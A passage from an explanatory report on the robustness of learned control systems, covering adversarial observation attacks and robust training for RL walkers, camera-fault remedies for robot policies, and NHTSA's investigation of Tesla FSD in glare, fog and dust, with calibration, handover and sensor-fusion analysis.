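where $R_{\max}$ is the largest possible reward in one step. With γ = 0.99, rewards matter over roughly 1/(1 − γ), or 100, steps. The square of that number appears in the bound, much as the square of the task length appears in Ross and Bagnell's result. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the total cannot exceed 100, but the bound is about 19,800 × *D*. It therefore says nothing unless *D* is below about 0.5%.

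The bound still suggests training with a penalty on the largest change in action that a permitted false observation can cause. Zhang and colleagues tested this method on simulated walking bodies. The Hopper has one leg, and the Humanoid has a state of 376 numbers. The attacks could change each number by up to 0.075 after scaling. The table shows average rewards for one version of the penalty.

| Body and training | No attack | Random changes | Strongest attack |
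|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, ordinary | 3,168 | 2,915 | 734 |
| Hopper, attacked on half the training steps | 174 | 141 | 42 |
| Hopper, with the penalty | 3,523 | 3,080 | 1,403 |
| Humanoid, ordinary | 5,271 | 5,648 | 884 |
| Humanoid, attacked on half the training steps | 234 | 240 | 98 |
| Humanoid, with the penalty | 6,624 | 6,614 | 6,074 |

As with image classifiers, random changes within the budget had little effect, but changes chosen by an attacker ruined performance. Simply adding attacks to training, which works for classifiers, left both bodies barely able to walk. One likely reason is that a reinforcement learner collects its own training data, so a walker that falls immediately gathers few examples of walking. A classifier receives the same photographs whether or not it classifies them correctly.

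These policies read simulated body positions, not camera images. Zhang and colleagues also tested policies that play Atari games from the screen, where changes of 1/255 per pixel lowered an ordinary Pong policy's score from 21, the best possible, to −21, the worst. The adversary in these tests could change each pixel only slightly, whereas moving a robot's camera changes many pixels by far more. The follow-up *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary* (2021) distinguishes false observations from changes to the world itself, such as a heavier load, which need a different kind of robust training.

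### Choosing a remedy

Training on varied data is the best-supported remedy for moved cameras. Fei and colleagues further trained a version of OpenVLA-OFT on more than 20,000 successful runs under varied conditions. Its success rate rose from 55.6% to 92.8% with a moved camera, and from 78.6% to 89.3% with image noise. When the arm started in an unusual position, the rate rose only from 21.7% to 30.3%. The training runs covered the same seven kinds of variation as the test, so these gains, like those of the restoration network, may not extend to other kinds.

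Restoration is easier to add to an existing robot because it leaves the policy unchanged. It suits faults that leave most of the scene visible, such as lines or drops on the image, and the designers must know the likely faults in advance. To penalise changes in action, they need only set a limit on the size of the disturbance, but a limit large enough to include fog or a new viewpoint would also include images that require different actions. Large perturbation budgets create the same conflict for classifiers. No experiment described here compares the three remedies on the same robot and tasks.

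Any remedy that runs during the task also takes time. The restoration network needs 10 to 50 milliseconds per image, which is at most one step for a robot that acts 20 times a second. SALT makes the robot wait while it updates the policy and plans again. In the tests by Chen and colleagues, delaying every command by five steps reduced the seven models' success rates to between 16 and 45% of their clean values, even with undamaged camera images.

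## Tesla's driver assistance in glare, fog and dust

Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) steers, accelerates and brakes a car using camera images while a human driver supervises. When the images become too poor to use, the driver can take over, a safeguard that the robots in the last experiments lacked. But the driver needs to be warned in time. Since October 2024, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator, has been investigating whether FSD gives that warning in sun glare, fog and airborne dust.

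### From four crashes to nine

NHTSA opened a preliminary evaluation (PE24031) of an estimated 2,410,002 vehicles on 17 October 2024. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2024) describes four crashes in which a Tesla had entered an area of poor visibility with FSD engaged. One car struck and killed a pedestrian, and another crash involved a reported injury. According to *Feds Question Using Tesla FSD in Fog or Sun Glare*, the car in the fatal crash was a 2021 Model Y and the other three were Model 3s.

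On 18 March 2026, NHTSA replaced the evaluation with an engineering analysis, EA26002, which covers an estimated 3,203,754 vehicles. The agency has to complete the analysis before it can seek a recall, but opening an analysis is not a finding that the cars are defective. According to Electrek's *Tesla is one step away from having to recall FSD*, this step usually takes up to 18 months, so it could last until September 2027. NHTSA now counts nine incidents and is examining six recent ones that may be related.

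Press accounts of the casualties differ. Electrek reports one death and one injury, while *NHTSA steps up Tesla FSD probe* (Chakraborty, 2026) cites one fatal crash and two injury crashes. The difference arises because NHTSA's table lists one death, one injury and two "injury incidents", with no explanation of how two incidents produced one injury.

The allegation has also narrowed. In 2024, NHTSA asked whether FSD's controls reacted appropriately to poor visibility. It now asks about degradation detection, the software that should recognise when poor visibility is impairing the cameras and alert the driver. Tesla developed this software in mid-2021, when it began to drop radar and rely on cameras alone.

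### Late alerts and missed vehicles

NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) closed the preliminary evaluation. It reports that in the crashes NHTSA reviewed, FSD failed to detect common conditions that impaired its view, or gave no alert until immediately before the crash. Tesla's answers to the agency revealed additional crashes in similar conditions, where the system missed the problem or warned too late for the driver to react. In each of these, FSD lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it. NHTSA does not say how many additional crashes there were, or whether the nine include them.

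These statements are about particular crashes. About FSD's warnings in general, NHTSA says only that the data "raise concerns", and it still refers to an "alleged defect".

The fatal crash happened on 28 November 2023. Tesla reported it to NHTSA on 27 June 2024 and began to develop an update to degradation detection the next day. The timing suggests a connection but doesn't prove one. Tesla later estimated that the update, had it been in the cars, "may have affected" three of the nine incidents, which doesn't mean it would have prevented them. In the document opening its engineering analysis, NHTSA raised concerns about the updated system as well as the original. In March 2026, the agency still did not know when Tesla had released the update or which cars had it.

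The true number of crashes may be higher than nine. Tesla told NHTSA that limits in its data and labelling had prevented it from identifying all such crashes uniformly, and the agency believes this could have led to under-reporting. Seven of the nine incidents came from the media or from a standing order that requires manufacturers to report certain crashes, and two came from Tesla. NHTSA's *Opening Resume ODI Report Identification Numbers* (2026) confirms that none came from owners' complaints. NHTSA's *Information Request ID AQ25002-01* (2025), part of a separate audit, says that Tesla filed many reports several months or more after the crashes.

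### The questions of July 2026

NHTSA sent Tesla 24 requests on 2 July 2026 in *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026). It defines reduced visibility as conditions that the car cannot clear for itself, which excludes rain that the wipers can handle and darkness that the headlights can handle. NHTSA asks how long FSD takes to recognise reduced visibility, to alert the driver and to disengage, and how far away it can detect and classify objects in clear air, fog, smoke and glare.

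NHTSA also asks about the detector itself, which has two versions that Tesla calls Legacy Vision Failsafe and Vision Failsafe Ranker. For each version, it asks how many examples of fog, glare and dust were used in training, what threshold triggers it, and how often it was right and wrong. The agency also asks why Tesla changed the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed its chime in 2024. It lists fifteen public statements, including Tesla's claim that FSD can drive in whiteout conditions, and asks whether each implies more capability than the system has.

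One of NHTSA's requests is for everything related to an internal Tesla document titled "Radar Saves Us", which the agency says appears relevant to Tesla's understanding of the limits of a camera-only system. Electrek's *NHTSA targets Tesla’s ‘Radar Saves Us’ document in FSD crash probe* (2026) says the document almost certainly contains Tesla's own evidence that radar catches what cameras miss. The contents are not public, so this is a guess from the title.

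At Tesla's request, NHTSA extended the deadline for eight answers from 12 August to 23 September, including those on the radar document, the individual crashes and the design of the alerts (*Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01*, 6 August 2026). As of early October, the investigation appears to be open, with no recall announced. Even complete answers from Tesla may reveal little to the public. Land Line's *Tesla ‘self-driving’ feature under scrutiny as feds ramp up investigation* found that nearly all of the 55 documents on the investigation's page were fully redacted or contained Tesla's requests for redaction.

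### Warning early enough

A simple calculation shows why the intervals matter. Let *v* be the car's speed, *t* the time from the first sign of trouble until the driver brakes, and *a* the deceleration. The distance the car needs is

$$d = vt+\frac{v^2}{2a}.$$

A car travelling at 30 metres per second (108 km/h) and braking at 7 metres per second squared takes 64 metres to stop. If detection, the alert and the driver's reaction take three seconds in total, the car travels 90 metres before braking begins, so it needs 154 metres altogether to stop. In fog that hides everything beyond 80 metres, a warning triggered by the sight of a stopped car comes too late, even if the system recognises it instantly.

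The detector therefore has to respond to the fog itself, before an obstacle comes into view. Alternatively, the system can slow to a speed at which the visible distance is enough, here about 18.5 metres per second (67 km/h). Glare leaves less time, because a car can come over a hill and face a low sun within a second.

### Calibration and the cost of handing over

One possible signal is the model's own confidence. This works only if the confidence is calibrated, so that it matches how often the model is right. To measure calibration error, researchers sort *n* answers into groups with similar confidence and compute

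$$\text{ECE}=\sum_b \frac{n_b}{n}\,\big|\text{accuracy}_b-\text{confidence}_b\big|,$$

where $n_b$ is the number of answers in group *b*. ECE stands for expected calibration error. As an invented example, take 1,000 decisions that a driving system makes in fog.

| Stated confidence | Decisions | Right | Actual accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 600 | 510 | 85% |
| 75% | 300 | 180 | 60% |
| 55% | 100 | 40 | 40% |

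The calibration error is 0.6 × 0.10 + 0.3 × 0.15 + 0.1 × 0.15, or 12 percentage points. Confidence is too high in every group, but higher confidence still goes with higher accuracy.

The system can also abstain, which in a car means handing over to the driver. In 1970, the engineer C. K. Chow worked out when a classifier should do this. If a wrong decision is ten times as bad as a handover, the system should hand over whenever the probability of error exceeds one in ten. The next table counts each handover as 1 and each error as 10.

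| Rule | Handovers | Errors | Cost predicted from confidence | Actual cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never hand over | 0 | 270 | 1,500 | 2,700 |
| Hand over below 60% confidence | 100 | 210 | 1,150 | 2,200 |
| Hand over below 90% confidence | 400 | 90 | 700 | 1,300 |
| Always hand over | 1,000 | 0 | 1,000 | 1,000 |

A threshold based on the system's stated confidence would be set at 90%, with 30 errors expected. The system would actually make 90 errors, and handing over every time would have been better. When confidence scores rank cases well, a designer can reduce errors by making the system abstain more often, but the right threshold depends on how well those scores are calibrated in the conditions where the system operates.

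Handing control back to the driver too readily also causes problems. Suppose visibility is poor in 100 of every 10,000 minutes of driving, and a detector catches 95 of them but gives a false alarm in 2% of the others. It will produce 198 false alarms, about two for every correct one, and drivers may learn to ignore the warning. A stricter threshold would cause fewer false alarms but miss more poor visibility. NHTSA asks Tesla for details of any changes made to reduce false detections and unnecessary braking in poor visibility, and of any trade-offs Tesla observed.

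### Confidence in damaged images

Calibration tends to fail when images get worse. Yaniv Ovadia and colleagues tested this in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (2019) on several kinds of shifted data, including photographs corrupted at increasing severity. The models' confidence became less reliable as severity increased, whichever method they tried. Temperature scaling, a standard correction that divides a model's scores by a constant chosen on undamaged data, worked well on similar data but much less well on damaged images. Averaging the answers of several separately trained networks worked best overall, and a handful of networks gave most of the benefit.

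Matthias Minderer and colleagues (2021) found in *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* that recent image classifiers, especially those without convolutions, were among the best calibrated and that their calibration declined less under distribution shift. But recent systems can still be badly overconfident, as the compressed vision-language model was even on undamaged pictures.

Better calibration does not always mean better detection of individual errors. In *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection in Image Classification* (2023), Paul Jaeger and colleagues compared many ways of predicting which of a model's answers were wrong, including on corrupted images. The simplest method, which uses the probability the model gives to its top answer, performed best overall. More elaborate confidence scores mostly did not deliver the improvement their inventors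 had reported.

An object detector in a car gives a confidence only for the objects it reports, whereas an image classifier gives every picture a label and a confidence. If fog hides another car completely, the detector may output nothing at that spot, just as it would for an empty road, so there is no low score to trigger a warning.

In some crashes, FSD never detected the vehicle ahead. To recognize degraded visibility, a detector needs some measure of the image itself, such as how far away road markings remain visible or how many pixels are at maximum brightness. It can also compare what the system detects now with what it detected a moment ago, since a lead vehicle that the system stops detecting on a straight road may still be there. NHTSA has asked Tesla to explain how its degradation detector works.

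### Tesla's case for cameras alone

Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, has publicly defended the removal of radar. He wrote in a post, quoted in Jalopnik's *NHTSA Steps Up Investigation Into Tesla FSD In Low Visibility Conditions*, that vision had become so good that radar lowered the signal-to-noise ratio. He added that people drive with eyes and brains, so cameras and neural networks should be the way to a general solution. In private messages that Electrek published, he conceded that cameras with high-resolution radar would be better than cameras alone. He said he left it out because no such radar existed. Electrek disputes this, saying such radar is now common.

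The worry about conflicting signals is reasonable. Suppose in fog a camera system misses a stopped vehicle 10% of the time and radar misses it 20% of the time, independently. Suppose on an empty road the camera gives a false detection 1% of the time and the radar 3%.

| Rule for braking | Missed vehicles | False braking |
|---|---|---|
| Camera alone | 10% | 1% |
| Brake if either sensor detects something | 2% | about 4% |
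| Brake only if both do | 28% | 0.03% |

Adding the radar with either simple rule reduces one kind of error and increases the other. A car that brakes for no reason on a motorway can also cause a crash, so a designer with a crude radar might well remove it.

Adding a sensor cannot make the best possible rule perform worse, because the rule can always give the extra readings no weight. Radar can harm performance only if the system weighs it badly, for example by keeping old weights after a sensor has degraded. A system could rely mostly on cameras in clear air and give radar more weight in fog, but it would have to detect the fog, which is the ability under investigation.

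Radar could also help with the detection. If radar shows a large object 60 metres ahead where the cameras show an empty road, the disagreement is evidence that one of them is failing. Without radar, a Tesla can only compare its several cameras with each other, and fog affects all of them at once, so their agreement is weak evidence that they are working. Radar is less likely to fail at the same time because its waves are about 4 millimetres long, hundreds of times the size of a typical fog droplet, and pass through fog with little scattering.

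Tesla also tries to get more information from its cameras. On an earnings call in April 2025, it announced a "direct photon-counting" capability that it said eliminates the degradation caused by glare. If this means using the sensor's raw readings instead of a processed picture, it could recover detail that the processing discards, but it cannot recover detail from pixels that are already at their maximum or light that fog or dust has scattered. NHTSA has asked for the test results and a list of the cars that have the feature.

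### Lidar, radar and simulated weather

Benchmarks for 3D object detection, which test how well a system locates cars, pedestrians and other objects around a vehicle, give some indication of how much sensors other than cameras add. In *Benchmarking Robustness of 3D Object Detection to Common Corruptions in Autonomous Driving*, Yinpeng Dong and colleagues (2023) applied 27 kinds of simulated disturbance to camera images and to readings from lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses. The table gives rounded results for three models on nuScenes-C, one of their corrupted datasets. The score is mean average precision, which runs from 0 to 100 and is higher when a system finds more of the objects and reports fewer false ones.

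| Model and sensors | Clear | Fog | Strong sunlight | Snow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BEVFormer, cameras | 42 | 33 | 42 | 6 |
| CenterPoint, lidar | 59 | 44 | 54 | 56 |
| BEVFusion, cameras and lidar | 68 | 54 | 64 | 63 |

Dong and colleagues concluded that camera-only models were extremely vulnerable to image corruption and that models combining cameras and lidar were more robust. The snow results strongly support this. In fog, however, the combined model, BEVFusion, and the camera-only model, BEVFormer, each lost about a fifth of their scores, and the lidar model lost a quarter. Lidar uses light, which fog scatters, so unlike radar it is not an independent safeguard in fog. BEVFusion still scored higher in fog than BEVFormer did in clear air.

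The camera model's score in the sunlight column was unchanged, which suggests that the simulated sun covered only a small part of the scene or did not overwhelm the camera as the real sun can. The result is therefore weak evidence that the model can handle real glare.

Recordings from real roads are more relevant but include fewer direct comparisons. For *Seeing Through Fog Without Seeing Fog* (2020), Mario Bijelic and colleagues drove more than 10,000 kilometres in northern Europe with cameras, lidar, radar and other sensors. They trained a network only on clear weather and had it weight each sensor by the entropy of its current readings, a measure of how much they vary. A camera image of uniform grey fog has low entropy, so it gets less weight. In bad weather, the network outperformed single sensors and simpler ways of combining them. The method directly addresses the problem of conflicting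 signals, at least in the conditions they recorded.

Dong-Hee Paek and colleagues compared radar with lidar in *K-Radar* (2022), a collection of drives in conditions including fog, rain and snow. Their radar recorded height as well as distance, direction and speed, unlike the ordinary car radar that Musk criticised. Sleet and heavy snow sharply reduced detection from lidar but had much less effect on detection from this radar.

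An additional sensor can also become a weak point. Tingting Liang and colleagues noted in 2022 that many systems combining cameras and lidar used the lidar readings to decide where to look in the camera images, so they could detect nothing when the lidar failed. To benefit from redundancy, designers have to make each sensor useful without the other and test the system with one switched off.

The evidence favours adding good radar or lidar to cameras for driving in poor visibility. It does not show that radar would have prevented any of the nine crashes. Showing that would require reconstructing each crash, including the speed, the road and what a particular radar would have detected. FSD is also a much larger system than any of the models in these benchmarks, and none of the benchmarks tested it.

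### Nine crashes without a denominator

Dividing nine crashes by 3.2 million vehicles gives one per 356,000, but this is not a failure rate. The 3.2 million includes every car in which FSD has ever been active, even those that have never met fog with it engaged. A useful rate would be

$$\frac{\text{crashes with FSD engaged in reduced visibility}}{\text{miles driven with FSD engaged in reduced visibility}}.$$

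Nobody has published the mileage needed to turn the nine crashes into a rate. Nine crashes would be 0.9 per million miles over 10 million miles, but 0.009 over a billion. Even a known rate would have to be compared with that of people driving similar cars in similar fog, since they also crash more often in fog than in clear weather.

The crash count is also uncertain. Given chance variation alone, a count of nine is compatible with an underlying average of about 4 to 17, and under-reporting could make the real count higher. Investigators also selected these crashes because visibility was poor and FSD was engaged. Since a warning followed by a safe takeover produces no crash report, these crashes cannot be used to estimate how often FSD gives a timely warning.

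The same gap weakens claims in Tesla's favour. In questions published by Senator Markey's office (2026), lawmakers asked whether NHTSA had obtained the exposure figures behind claims that FSD is seven or ten times safer than human driving. The office also published an allegation that Tesla's data may undercount the worst crashes, because a car whose communication system is destroyed cannot send a report. The allegation does not include an estimate of the size of any undercount.

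In July 2026, NHTSA asked Tesla for its monthly mileage since July 2024, broken down by driving mode and vehicle model. This would help, but the request does not separate miles by visibility, and the period begins after the fatal crash of November 2023. Tesla could estimate the miles driven in poor visibility by counting those on which its software detected it, but that would leave out the miles on which the detector failed. Matching each car's location to independent weather records would avoid this problem for fog, and the position of the sun could help identify likely glare.
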